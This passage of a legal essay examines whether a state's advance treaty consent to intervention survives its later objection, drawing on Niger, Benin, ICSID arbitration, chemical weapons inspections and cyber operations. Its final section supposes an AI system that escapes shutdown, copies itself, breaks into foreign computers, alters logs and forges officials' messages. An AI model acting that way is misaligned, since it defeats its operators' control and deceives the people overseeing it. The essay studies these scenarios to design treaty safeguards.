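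The opposition is not much clearer as legal evidence. Konchak observes that neither Mali nor Burkina Faso expressly denied that the protocol gave ECOWAS the power to intervene. Their threat still mattered legally, because the validity of Niger's earlier consent could have determined which side was the aggressor in a regional war. Mali and Burkina Faso could have argued that they were helping Niger to resist an armed attack only if that consent was invalid, since ECOWAS's troops would not have been attacking Niger if they had its valid consent.

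ECOWAS seems to have held back mainly for political reasons. Konchak counts eleven member states that had committed to supporting an intervention, so the bloc may well have had the votes that the African Union lacked over Burundi. But Nigeria's Senate urged President Bola Tinubu, who chaired ECOWAS, to strengthen diplomacy, and Niger's northern neighbour Algeria opposed force. Chad also preferred a diplomatic solution, according to *ECOWAS must look beyond the use of force in Niger*, a commentary from ISS, an African security research institute. None of this shows that the governments thought the junta had cancelled Niger's consent.

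### Two assumptions about who spoke for Niger

Whether an invasion of Niger in August 2023 would have been lawful depends on who could speak for the country and on which view of advance consent is correct. The table gives the result for each combination.

| Position | If Bazoum spoke for Niger | If the junta spoke for Niger |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty binds until the state lawfully leaves | Lawful | Lawful |
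| Consent stands until the state revokes it | Lawful, because Bazoum had not revoked it | Unlawful, unless coup leaders temporarily lack the power to revoke |
| Every operation needs a fresh request | Lawful only if Bazoum had asked for force | Unlawful |
| The clause is void or needs Security Council approval | Lawful only if Bazoum had asked for force or the Council had approved | Unlawful without the Council's approval |

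Corten (2023) reports in *La crise du Niger et les perspectives d'intervention militaire* that the junta held most of Niger's territory and institutions, so under a test of control it soon spoke for the state. Buchan and Tsagourias prefer a test of democratic legitimacy, under which Bazoum was still the president. They point out that neither Kabbah nor Barrow controlled his country when he asked for help. They also rely on the UN Security Council's press statement, though it carries less weight than the resolution that recognised Barrow.

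In Just Security, Svenja Raube describes a way to combine the two tests. Scholars widely agree, she writes, that states should presume a government they have recognised keeps its authority even after its control has become "fictitious". The Security Council took a similar approach to Cyprus when it received Makarios four days after the coup. This presumption favours Bazoum in early August 2023. But some lawyers still require a minimum of real control, and Raube doubts that Bazoum had even that, since he was a prisoner and the army appeared to support the coup. The presumption also becomes harder to defend the longer the officers stay in power.

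If Bazoum was still president, the protocol could have spared ECOWAS from proving that he had invited an invasion. His newspaper article did not mention force, and Buchan and Tsagourias accept that an invitation must specifically request it. They consider whether the context made his appeal an implied invitation. They argue that the judges in the Congo case found consent to military action in a general promise to cooperate on border security.

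That comparison is weak. The Lieber Institute's *The Niger Coup and the Prospect of ECOWAS Military Intervention* (2023), an earlier version of the same argument, acknowledges that the judges also relied on how Congo and Uganda behaved afterwards. Niger had no such history with an ECOWAS force, and Congo's permission was not legally based on the border protocol. A lawyer who requires a fresh request would probably conclude that Bazoum had not made one, while under the revocation rule his silence about force did not matter.

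Raube thinks that if the junta had become Niger's government, it had implicitly revoked the country's consent by repeatedly rejecting any intervention. According to Buchan and Tsagourias, Omar Hammady argued in September 2023 that the new regime's opposition amounted to a withdrawal of consent. Buchan and Tsagourias disagree, calling the junta's statement a "political gimmick" and its threat a bluff. They argue that Niger could withdraw its consent only by following the treaty's exit rules.

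Buchan and Tsagourias add that ECOWAS's founding treaty is more like a constitution than a contract. It created institutions with their own powers, so members agreed to be subject to those powers while they belonged. This may explain why a new government cannot ignore the bloc's ordinary decisions. The argument is less convincing for military intervention because, as they acknowledge, the founding treaty contains no right to intervene. That right comes from the 1999 protocol, which has its own exit clause.

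They also overstate the Congo judgment in writing that the judges rejected the idea that a state may withdraw consent to intervention at will. The judges let Congo withdraw its informal permission at will, and did not decide whether a treaty makes withdrawal harder.

### The case for limiting revocation after a coup

Under the revocation rule, whoever becomes the government can cancel the state's consent. Some scholars would make a temporary exception for coup leaders. Raube explains that this exception matters only if the overthrown president has lost the authority to speak for the state, because until then the coup leaders have no power to revoke anything. Once other states accept them as the government, the exception would stop them from canceling the consent immediately.

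The members of ECOWAS agreed that a coup would permit intervention, but a successful coup brings to power the people with the strongest reason to refuse it. If they can revoke the consent with a broadcast, completing the coup lets them cancel the permission that the coup triggered. Niyo therefore argues that the law should restrict revocation in such cases, at least temporarily, to preserve the purpose of clauses that protect democracy. Raube thinks a limit on revocation would give Article 25(e) "teeth", although she does not commit herself to one.

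Such a limit need not strip the junta of all authority. Raube distinguishes between holding a government to a decision the state has already made and denying that the government can speak for the state at all. The junta could still appoint ambassadors, collect taxes and sign new treaties, but it would have to accept, for a time, a permission that an earlier government had given. ECOWAS members had also declared "zero tolerance for power obtained or maintained by unconstitutional means" in a further protocol in 2001, so West African officers planning a coup have little basis for claiming that the rule surprised them.

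Even without a limit on revocation, ECOWAS could rely on the clause while a coup was under way, or while other states continued to recognise a president who was missing or in prison. In Niger those conditions probably lasted for at least a few weeks. The limit would matter mainly if ECOWAS took longer than that to act.

Neither Raube nor Niyo specifies how long the limit should last. The protocol's one-year notice period is a possible answer, because the members themselves chose it as the time a state must wait before escaping its obligations. A junta that gave notice on its first day in power would then regain full control over consent a year later. For coup governments, the revocation rule would be close to the view that the treaty binds until the state lawfully leaves, though an elected president could still revoke the permission at once.

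### Effective control and the risk of abuse

The main objection is that the traditional test of control ignores how a government came to power. Even Buchan and Tsagourias acknowledge that this makes the test politically neutral. The test also reflects what an invasion of Niger would have involved, since ECOWAS's soldiers would have faced the Nigerien army and aimed to remove the people running the state.

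Raube's distinction between limiting one power and denying all authority only partly answers this. A junta may sign a trade agreement or borrow money without much concern for its legal status, but all its other powers depend on its power to refuse entry to an army that has come to overthrow it. A lawyer who accepts that the junta is the government in every other respect needs a strong reason to make an exception here, and the only reason Raube and Niyo offer is the purpose of the protocol. So far the limit is a proposal about how the law should develop. ECOWAS did not invade Niger, so other states never had to accept or reject the limit.

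The limit would also make abuse easier by leaving nobody in the country able to cancel the permission. The junta could not revoke it, and the ousted president might be in the junta's custody. Buchan and Tsagourias argue that if the junta pressed Bazoum into rejecting an intervention that another Nigerien official had requested, his statement would not count, because he would not have made it freely. They accept that he could freely reject an intervention, but a captive president who sincerely feared that an invasion would get his family killed would struggle to prove that he was speaking freely. Four governments on the Mediation and Security Council could then send in troops even if both sides in the country opposed it.

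It is also difficult to decide which governments deserve this protection, because the protocol does not define a democratically elected government. A president who has rewritten the constitution to stay in office could still appeal to the clause if his neighbours considered his election valid. In a later report on the region, ISS urged ECOWAS to revise its rules on democracy so that it could act against constitutional manipulation, and to clarify how it would use force. ISS also found some popular sympathy for coup leaders. Raube saw no clearly significant popular movement behind Bazoum in Niger. The claim that ECOWAS would be enforcing the people's will is therefore weaker there than it was in The Gambia, where voters had just chosen Barrow.

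These objections are stronger against a long time limit than a short one. A few weeks after a coup, an elected president may still have a viable claim to office, and intervention may prevent the officers from consolidating power. After a year, the intervening states would be removing an established government and might have to occupy the country to keep its replacement in power. Even in August 2023, Raube warned that an intervention could destabilise Niger and become a proxy war between the region's juntas and its elected governments.

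### The exit of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger

The three military governments' departure from ECOWAS took effect on 29 January 2025, reducing the bloc from fifteen members to twelve (ECOWAS, 2025).

If the treaty binds a state until it lawfully leaves, ECOWAS had permission to reverse the Niger coup for about eighteen months, from July 2023 until Niger's exit took effect in January 2025. If a state can revoke its consent by objecting, the junta's objection may have ended that permission as early as August 2023, provided that the junta was the government and no special limit applied. On either view, ECOWAS has had no treaty consent to act in Niger, Mali or Burkina Faso since January 2025, and would need a request or the Security Council's approval.

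The protocol requires a year's notice of withdrawal, separate from the notice for leaving ECOWAS, so a lawyer could argue that a state which leaves only the bloc is still a party to the protocol. The argument is unlikely to succeed, because the members set up the intervention procedure within ECOWAS and for its member states. The separate exit clause is more useful to a government that wants to stay in the common market but escape the intervention clause.

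ECOWAS now treats the three states as former members, so it has also accepted that military governments could withdraw them. The Organization of American States, by contrast, refused to recognise a withdrawal by coup leaders in Honduras in 2009. ECOWAS would now find it harder to argue that a junta can never speak for its state. It could still argue that a junta may leave after a year's notice but may not revoke consent immediately. Future coup leaders who understand this will probably give notice as soon as they take power.

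### The attempted coup in Benin in 2025

On 7 December 2025, soldiers in Benin announced on state television that they had removed President Patrice Talon. Loyal troops resisted, and Talon remained in office. Benin's foreign ministry sent Nigeria a diplomatic note asking for immediate air support, according to the Nigerian State House's *President Tinubu Commends Nigeria’s Armed Forces for Protecting Democracy in Benin Republic* (2025). Nigerian jets then helped dislodge the plotters from the television station and a military camp. Sahara Reporters' *Nigeria deployed jets, troops after Benin twice requested emergency help* (2025) reports that Benin's second request was for surveillance aircraft under its own coordination and ground troops that would carry out only approved missions. France also helped defeat the plot, according to New Vision's *Benin president reshuffles army top brass a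 year after foiled coup* (2026).

ECOWAS also relied on the protocol. Its *Statement on the Republic of Benin* (2025) cited Article 25(e) and announced that the ECOWAS chair had ordered parts of the standby force to deploy. DW reported that the troops came from Ghana, Ivory Coast, Nigeria and Sierra Leone, and were sent to support Benin's government and army. African Business' *Nigeria flexes muscles with Benin coup intervention* (2025) calls the response the first military intervention to stop a coup under the 1999 protocol.

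Nigerian officials gave both justifications. Tinubu's spokesman said Nigeria "was invited", while the air force said it had acted under ECOWAS's security protocols and the standby force's mandate, according to allAfrica's *NAF Clarifies Deployment of Fighter Jets in Benin Republic Coup Response* (2025). On almost any view, the request was enough to make the operation lawful, because Talon was the recognised president and still held power. The soldiers who opposed the operation had not become the government, so they could not object on Benin's behalf or revoke its consent.

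The request also made defects in ECOWAS's procedure less important. The chair ordered the deployment after "consultation" among the members of the Mediation and Security Council, and the statement did not mention a vote. Under the protocol, the Council authorises interventions by a two-thirds majority, although the executive secretary may take urgent measures in consultation with the chair. If the plotters had captured Talon and taken control of the country, ECOWAS would have had to show that this consultation met the protocol's requirements. Because his government asked for help, ECOWAS could rely on that request even if the consultation fell short.

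Benin is still better evidence than The Gambia that ECOWAS regards Article 25(e) as a working legal basis, because ECOWAS named the article in Benin and had not done so in The Gambia. But its members did not have to choose between relying on the protocol and relying on the government's request. *A Foiled Coup in Benin, and a Win for ECOWAS and Nigeria* contrasts the response with Tinubu's failure to dislodge the junta in Niger. The two cases differed just as much legally, because Benin's government wanted the troops, while in Niger ECOWAS would have had to fight the people who had replaced the government.

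## Whether the answer changes when the action is not military

The disputes over advance consent, from Cyprus to Benin, have concerned soldiers. But states also use treaties to permit action short of force, such as inspecting a factory or working remotely on computers in another country. The case for letting a present objection prevail is much weaker for such action, because it depends mostly on the ban on force. An objecting state may still be able to stop the action in practice by refusing to cooperate.

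Suppose the republic's treaty of 2000 contains two milder clauses. One lets the other members send unarmed inspectors to any plant they suspect of making chemical weapons. The other lets them delete malicious software from computers in the republic if criminals are using those computers to attack hospitals abroad. The other members invoke both clauses in 2018, and the president refuses both.

### What remains of the case for the objection

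The argument from peremptory norms largely does not apply to non-military action. A state's ordinary duties to respect foreign territory and to stay out of other states' internal affairs are not on the International Law Commission's 2022 list of such norms. The list is not exhaustive, but states routinely set these duties aside by agreement, as when they admit foreign customs officers or military aircraft. Even Olivier Corten, who interprets the prohibition on force strictly, accepts that a host must follow treaty procedures to withdraw permission for a foreign garrison, so it would be odd to give unarmed inspectors a weaker right to stay.

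Territorial sovereignty is still a good reason for requiring permission, but it does not show that a state can end a permission given by treaty whenever it likes. In the Kiel Canal case, the judges treated making treaty commitments as an exercise of sovereignty. The best evidence that a state can end such permission at will is the United Nations' withdrawal of its peacekeepers from Egypt in 1967 at Egypt's request, since they were not there to fight Egypt. But Wippman's concern for the host state's autonomy applies more strongly to a foreign force that stays for years than to inspectors who leave within days.

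The objection from self-determination applies when foreigners influence who governs a country or how, as when an army removes a president. It doesn't apply to a chemist taking soil samples at a factory. It would have some force if a treaty gave outsiders lasting control over something like a country's telephone network, because the people there could no longer decide an important part of their public life.

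Non-military action is also less likely to escalate. Unarmed inspectors are unlikely to start a battle unless soldiers are sent to force their entry. Remote operations carry a different risk, because technicians who find foreign code in a government network may be unable to tell a permitted clean-up from the first stage of an attack.

The president therefore has a fairly weak legal case against both clauses. Unless their wording lets him refuse, his only argument would be sovereignty, which the republic exercised when it agreed to them.

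### Consent to arbitration

The ICSID Convention of 1965, a widely used treaty, created a centre at the World Bank where foreign investors can bring claims against states that have agreed to arbitration. Article 25, in ICSID's *Jurisdiction of the Centre*, provides that once both sides have consented in writing, "no party may withdraw its consent unilaterally". The intervention clauses in the African treaties contain no such sentence.

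States usually offer arbitration to investors in a national law or in an investment treaty with another state. The investor is not a party to that treaty, so the state has made only an offer, as Schreuer (2010) explains in *Denunciation of the ICSID Convention and Consent to Arbitration*. The state's consent becomes irrevocable only when the investor accepts the offer in writing, which the investor can do by filing a claim.

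A state can leave the Convention on six months' notice, but under Article 72 its notice does not affect obligations arising from consent given before the notice arrived. Consent can therefore outlast the state's membership. Bolivia gave notice on 2 May 2007 and left on 3 November, and Ecuador gave notice in July 2009 and left the following January. Investors who had already accepted an offer from either state could still bring their claims.

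Lawyers disagree about whether a state is still bound to investors who accept its offer after the notice. Schreuer, who had written an expert opinion for Bolivia in one such dispute, argues that Article 72 protects only consent that both sides had given by then. Two tribunals hearing claims against Venezuela, which gave notice in 2012, disagreed. According to the law-firm website International Arbitration, the *Venoklim* tribunal took "consent" in Article 72 to mean the state's offer, while the *Favianca* tribunal thought one side's consent was not enough.

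The republic's president might borrow Schreuer's argument and say that the clauses of 2000 were standing offers, which the other members accept only when they vote to act, so he may withdraw them before a vote. But investors have to accept separately because they did not sign the treaty, whereas the other members signed the republic's treaty. On this comparison, the republic's consent was complete from the beginning.

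A state cannot stop an ICSID case by refusing to take part. If the state will not appoint an arbitrator, the World Bank's president can do so at the investor's request after 90 days. The tribunal may decide the case in the state's absence, although it must check that it has jurisdiction and that the claim is sound. Courts in every other member state must enforce an order to pay money as if it were a final judgment of their own. Collecting the money can be harder, because rules on state immunity protect many government assets from seizure. If the state does not comply, the investor's own government may take up the claim.

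Irrevocable consent works in arbitration because the arbitrators don't need the objecting state's cooperation. They can meet in Washington or Paris, hear only the other side, and issue an award without anyone entering the state's territory.

### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 requires its parties to admit foreign inspectors. It had 193 parties in December 2025, according to the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. Under Article IX, any party that suspects another of breaking the Convention can request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to any place on the other's territory. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry it out, and the suspected state "shall permit" them to do so.

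The requesting state must write to the OPCW's director-general and its Executive Council of 41 member states, identify the site and explain its suspicion. The Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and may do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the Convention's scope. Stopping it takes three quarters of all the Council's members, or 31 votes, and neither the requesting state nor the accused state may take part in the decision. Blocking an intervention was much easier for Burundi in 2016, because it needed only nineteen of the African Union's 54 members to withhold their votes.

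The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, part of an annex on verification, sets the timetable. These are the limits for a site that the state has not declared to the OPCW:

| Time limit | What happens |
|---|---|
| At least 12 hours before the team arrives in the country | The director-general sends the state the request and the site's location |
| 12 hours after arrival | The state begins recording vehicles that leave the site |
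| 24 hours after arrival | The state accepts the requested boundary of the site or proposes a wider one |
| 36 hours after arrival | The state has driven the team to the site |
| 72 hours after the team reaches the site | If the two sides still disagree, the state's proposed boundary becomes final |
| 108 hours after arrival in the country | The state gives access inside the requested boundary |

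A state can therefore comply fully and still keep inspectors outside a suspected building for four and a half days. Meanwhile, the inspectors can watch the exits and search departing lorries, within limits they negotiate with the state. They may not search people or private cars on their way out, so someone could carry out a small but important piece of evidence in a pocket.

Once inside, the inspectors have up to 84 hours unless the state agrees to more. The state may cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that nothing it has hidden is evidence of a violation. These protections probably helped make the duty to admit inspectors acceptable, since governments do not have to show them everything.

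As of July 2025, no state had requested a challenge inspection, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). The UN research institute UNIDIR (2026) reports that the OPCW had carried out 3,518 other chemical weapons inspections by the end of August 2025. Governments have avoided challenge inspections even when they were ready to use force. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, on 7 April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead.

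States have preferred milder steps. They can ask the Executive Council to obtain an explanation from another party, which must answer within ten days. France and other states jointly made such a request in March 2026, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In November the OPCW's director-general said that some states had sought clarification over Sudan, whose army is accused of using chlorine. The OPCW had also offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Chinese-language article from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The Council was still examining the allegations at the end of the month, according to Matiashe's *Diplomatic Setback at The Hague Fuels Pressure on Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). Sudan held a seat on the Council at the time, though it could not have voted on an inspection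 of its own territory.

The OPCW has also sent special missions to Syria, Ukraine, Britain and several other countries without using the challenge procedure. Some hosts asked for help, as Britain did after the 2018 nerve agent poisoning in Salisbury. In those cases the inspectors had ad hoc consent, so the missions did not test the promise in Article IX against an unwilling government.

### What inspectors can do if the state refuses

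An unwilling government could easily keep the inspectors out. They need visas, a designated entry point and clearance for their aircraft, and once they land, the inspected state has to drive them to the site. As of May 2025, 51 states had not designated an entry point, and 20 had not given the OPCW adequate visa information. The Convention required states to make these arrangements in advance, so some of the gaps are already breaches, although many probably come from neglect.

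If the state turns the team away, it breaks the Convention, but the Convention gives inspectors no power to force their way in. The Executive Council can recommend measures to the conference of all the parties, which may suspend some of the state's rights or, in grave cases, take the matter to the UN Security Council. Other governments will probably suspect that the state has something to hide.

Article IX creates a duty to admit, like Germany's duty to let the *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal. A right to enter against resistance would be a much larger concession. In many countries a lease lets the landlord inspect a flat after giving notice, but if the tenant bars the door, the landlord has to go to court rather than break it down.

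A middle possibility is that a treaty makes entry lawful without allowing anyone to overcome resistance. Suppose inspectors reached the suspected plant by an unguarded road after the president had refused them. If the republic had only promised to permit inspections, the inspectors would be violating its territory, even though its refusal broke the treaty. If the treaty itself gave permission, they could lawfully take their samples but would have to stop if guards blocked the way.

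The wording of Article IX mostly supports the narrower reading. "Shall permit" refers to permission that the inspected state has yet to give, and the procedures in the annex depend on that state's help at every stage. But the requesting state has a right to have the inspection take place "anywhere without delay", which sounds more like permission already given. No state has ever received a request, so nobody has had to choose between the readings.

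A treaty meant to overcome resistance would have to grant the power to use force separately. In *You're Gonna Need a Bigger Boat*, Koplow (2016) imagines a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons. Its parties could not safely disarm if one permanent member of the Security Council could block action against a state that cheated, so he proposes a new body, without a veto, that could authorise military strikes on the violator's weapons sites. This proposal again raises the objections based on peremptory norms and the Charter's priority over other treaties. Koplow calls it a close case but concludes that states could validly consent to such force in advance. Even if he is right, a state's refusal of an inspection would not by itself create a power to use force against it, because breaking a treaty does not license force.

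### Remote operations on foreign computers

The difference between promising permission and giving it matters most for remote operations. An operator in a neighbour's capital can delete software from a computer in the republic without entering the country. Like an arbitral tribunal, the operator can often proceed without the state's cooperation, but the work takes effect on the state's territory. If the republic promised only to permit such clean-ups, the president's refusal leaves the members without permission, even though they may well have the technical means to go ahead. If the clause itself authorises the clean-up and the republic remains bound by it, the members can lawfully act despite his refusal.

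Whether a state needs permission for operations on computers in another state depends on a rule that states dispute. The British government has said since 2018 that respect for sovereignty is not a separate rule for such operations, so one below the level of force is unlawful only if it breaks some other rule, such as the ban on intervention. The African Union's common position of January 2024 treats any unauthorised access by one state to computer systems on another's territory as a breach of sovereignty, however slight the harm. The Czech Republic, in a paper published a month later, also accepted that operations short of force can violate sovereignty.

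On the British view, deleting malicious code from a few private computers would therefore probably need no consent, and the president's objection would make little difference. On the African Union's view, the operation would be unlawful without consent, so the members would depend entirely on the clause for that consent.

States are closer together on when an operation amounts to force. Nessa, Kleczkowska and Hasar (2024), in *Digest of state practice*, collect several positions from the first half of 2024. Three of them compare the operation with conventional violence:

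- The African Union looks at scale and effects, and in particular at whether the operation is expected to cause comparable physical damage, injury or death.
- The Czech Republic also considers how severe, immediate, direct and invasive the operation is, and whether it has a military character.
- Austria counts injury, death and significant physical damage as force, but thinks an operation with no physical effects may qualify too.

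A UN working group on these questions ended in July 2025. Its members again agreed that international law applies to states' use of computers, but they did not settle where either threshold lies.

If the members went beyond deleting software and sent commands that made a chemical plant's safety valves fail, killing workers, all three positions would treat that as force. If they instead shut down the republic's bank payments for a week, Austria might call it force, while the African Union's emphasis on physical harm suggests that it would not. The payments shutdown could easily do the country more damage than a small factory fire.

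Physical effects matter partly because the states that wrote the ban on force in 1945 were thinking of armies and bombs. Governments can compare a wrecked turbine with what an explosive would have done to it, but they have no similar comparison for lost data. If an operation falls below the threshold of force, the members need only valid permission to enter the republic's computers, and a treaty can probably give permission that remains valid after an objection. If the operation is above the threshold, they again face the argument from peremptory norms and the doubts about whether old consent can cover force against a government that now objects.

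The African Union's position on international law in cyberspace calls the ban on force a peremptory norm with only two exceptions, self-defence and Security Council authorisation. It does not list consent or the Union's own right to intervene under Article 4(h). Opponents of advance consent could quote this against the Union, since its Assembly endorsed the position in February 2024. Defenders can answer that consent needs no exception if it keeps an operation outside the ban, and that a paper about cyberspace is a poor place to settle the meaning of Article 4(h).

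Effects are also hard to predict. A command that removes malicious software might crash a hospital server that relied on the same files, and patients could die. The African Union's wording refers to expected effects, so the clean-up might not count as force if even a careful operator could not have foreseen the accident. Austria's paper refers to effects that "are or would be" comparable with those of conventional force, so the actual deaths could count. Either way, the members could not easily argue that the republic, by agreeing to the removal of malicious software, had also agreed to the loss of a hospital's computers.

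The president's refusal might also give the members a second legal basis, one that would not be available for an invasion. If refusing breaks the treaty, they may take countermeasures, which cannot involve force but can include some computer operations. They would have to call on the republic to comply, and their response would have to be proportionate, reversible as far as possible, and intended to make the republic resume its obligations. Temporarily blocking a government website could meet that last requirement, but deleting the malicious software fits it poorly, because the members would be doing the job themselves instead of pressing the president to allow it. For the clean-up, they would still be better off relying on the consent the republic gave in 2000.

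## What advance consent could and could not secure in a treaty on AI emergencies

A treaty on AI emergencies would raise the questions about remote operations and armies together. Suppose an AI system keeps running after its operator has tried to stop it, and begins breaking into computers in other countries. Other states might want permission to suspend the system remotely, disconnect the data centre that runs it, seize the computers or, as a last resort, destroy them. A remote suspension may fall short of force, but seizing computers over a government's objection usually means sending armed people, and a missile strike is plainly force. If a single clause covered all of these measures, some of the permissions would be much more secure than others.

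### What is law and what is only a proposal

No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 authorises states or an international body to take any of these steps in an AI emergency. The closest to a general treaty on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States and the United Kingdom, but showed no date of entry into force. According to the Council of Europe (2026), only the European Union had ratified the convention, on 15 May 2026. The convention contains no intervention clause. It requires each party to manage the risks of AI within its own jurisdiction, for instance by assessing whether some uses need a ban.

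No international body exists to carry out a shutdown. In July 2025, China became the first major power to formally propose a dedicated AI institution, according to a post on the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that goes much further. It was published in November 2025 and written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The draft has no legal force, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an example of a possible agreement. It aims to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Parties would ban the largest training runs, the computations that produce new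 AI models, and keep large clusters of AI chips in monitored facilities. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus.

Article XII, the draft's intervention clause, applies when credible evidence shows that a state or anyone else is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Any party may then take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, chip seizures and military attacks on AI hardware. These must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, although in an emergency a party need not try sanctions or the Security Council first.

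The draft does not specify what happens if the target state objects. Its parties promise not to retaliate against a Protective Action that meets the conditions or treat it as aggression. If the target is a party, that promise looks a lot like advance consent. But the draft mainly relies on self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, including pre-emptive action. A state acting in self-defence does not need the target's consent, but the Charter requires an armed attack, and even lawyers who allow earlier action generally require that an attack be imminent. A group of states cannot widen that right by agreeing among themselves that a training run threatens everyone. If the treaty is meant to rely on consent as well, it should state that each party consents.

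A party may leave on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Before leaving, it must give up or disable its large chip clusters, and it "remains subject to Protective Actions" afterwards. Its position then resembles that of a state that has left ICSID, whose consent to arbitration can outlast its membership. Article XII cannot serve as consent from a state that never joined, so anyone attacking that state's data centres would need another legal basis.

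Article XII also addresses a different danger from the one described above. It probably does not apply if an existing AI model escapes its operator without being superintelligent, so a treaty on AI emergencies would need its own trigger.

### A data centre in state A

Suppose state A has ratified such a treaty. If an AI system copies itself to new computers after its operator has ordered it to stop, A must shut the system down. If A has not done so within thirty minutes, an international agency may suspend the computers remotely, and if that fails, the agency may authorise other parties to destroy them. At 9.00 one morning the agency notifies A that this has happened at a data centre outside the capital. At 10.00 A's prime minister replies that the system is under control and that nobody may touch it.

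| Position | A's own duty to shut the system down | Remote suspension after 10.00 | Military strike after 10.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty binds until A lawfully leaves | Still binding | Lawful | Lawful if the clause's conditions are met |
| Consent stands until A revokes it | Still binding | Probably lawful if short of force | Unlawful |
| Every operation needs a fresh request | Still binding | Probably lawful if short of force | Unlawful |
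| The clause on force is void or needs Security Council approval | Still binding, unless the whole treaty is void | Lawful if short of force, unless the whole treaty is void | Unlawful without the Council's approval |

The prime minister's objection does not affect A's own duty, because that duty does not depend on A permitting anyone else to act. A could still be right that the trigger has not occurred. If engineers regained control at 9.40, there may be nothing left to shut down, and the dispute is then about the evidence that they regained it.

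Advance consent to the remote suspension is fairly secure as long as the operation stays below the threshold of force, because the case for letting a later objection prevail is weak there. The clause must give permission, not just promise it, since the agency would be acting without A's cooperation. It should also limit the agency to halting identified computers. An operation that brought down the local power grid would look much more like force. CCDCOE's *Scenario 03*, a legal exercise from a cyber defence centre linked to NATO, examines when a remote operation that causes long blackouts is a use of force, an unlawful intervention or a breach of sovereignty.

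The strike is lawful only if the consent A gave at ratification survives its refusal, as Hathaway and colleagues would argue. The Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, on the law of sabotaging another state's AI, lists the affected state's consent as the first of three exceptions to the ban on force, but leaves open when the state must consent. The other parties might also claim self-defence if the system were doing serious damage abroad. Some states claim a right to use force against armed groups in a country that is unwilling or unable to stop them. That doctrine is disputed, and applying it to an AI system that acts on nobody's behalf would be new.

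Even valid consent might not make the strike lawful, because the laws of war protect civilian buildings whatever the government has signed. A data centre with both civilian and military uses can be a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage, as UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* explains. A commercial data centre running an uncontrolled system may not contribute to any military action. A treaty authorising strikes would have to address this separately, because A cannot consent on behalf of the civilians inside.

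### Defining the trigger and the permitted acts

Cyprus's treaty did not make clear whether "action" included force, and it let each guarantor power judge for itself whether there had been a breach. Other governments could therefore reject Turkey's landing without ruling on advance consent. Scher and colleagues avoid the first problem by naming military action, but their proposal still lets any party decide for itself that the evidence is credible. Their list of Protective Actions also gives only examples and sets no outer limit.

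A treaty could make the evidence easier to assess by presuming that anyone whose unauthorised AI development exceeds the treaty's limits is trying to build superintelligence. An accuser would then have to prove only the size of a training run, which chip records or electricity use may reveal, and not its purpose. The presumption would save time, but it could also expose a state to attack over a run that was large but harmless.

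In A's case, the trigger should likewise depend on events that instruments can record. The prime minister might say that the copies were a scheduled backup. Logs from the data centre could show whether that was true, but the system might have altered them, so the agency would also need outside evidence, such as records of network traffic. It would have to receive those records routinely, because by 9.00 it would be too late to negotiate access.

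A narrow trigger will miss some dangers. If an AI system persuaded its operators never to order it to stop, for example, the clause would not apply. Drafters may want to add a catch-all, as ECOWAS did when it let its council act in any other situation it chose. Scher and colleagues instead propose letting the head of the agreement's technical body change some limits at once when delay would be dangerous, for up to thirty days without the Executive Council's approval. That is reasonable for deciding what inspectors may see, but it would be hard to claim that A had consented to a military strike under a trigger the agency had rewritten the week before.

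### Acting without waiting for a vote

The African Union backed down over Burundi without a vote, perhaps partly because leaders doubted how serious the violence was. One episode doesn't show that collective decisions always fail, but an AI emergency would give reluctant governments even more room for doubt. A's diplomats could probably find experts within hours to say that the system was harmless, and governments without their own specialists would struggle to judge between competing experts.

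The procedures that Scher and colleagues propose are quick by diplomatic standards but too slow for the events at A's data centre. A party accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. A challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, after which the state has 24 hours to grant access. Nothing in the draft excludes a Council member from decisions about its own territory, so the United States and China could each block an inspection at home. The only fast option is a Protective Action, which also carries the greatest risk of abuse because a single state can launch it on its own judgement.

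A better model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. The agency could suspend A's computers at 9.30 without a vote, and the suspension could lapse after 48 hours unless a majority of the parties renewed it. If the alarm was false, the operator would lose two days' work, for which the treaty could provide compensation. The same procedure would be reckless for a strike, because nobody can undo a strike after a vote.

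A could still refuse in practice under a different voting rule. If its engineers cut the agency's connection at 10.01, the other parties would have a valid decision but no means of carrying it out, much as the African Union had too few available troops to send to Burundi.

### Saying who may revoke consent

After the coup in Niger, lawyers disagreed about who could speak for the state, and the ECOWAS protocol did not help them resolve this. In an emergency that lasts hours, there is no time for that argument. The treaty should name the officials who can withdraw A's consent and specify how they must do it. It should also cover what happens after a coup or if the government stops responding.

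In an AI emergency, unlike in the West African cases, the 10.00 message might be a forgery. A system able to escape its operator may also be able to imitate the prime minister's voice or write from a ministry's account. The treaty could require two named officials to confirm any objection over a line separate from A's ordinary networks, and keep the permission in place until they did. It should also state that the company owning the data centre cannot object on A's behalf.

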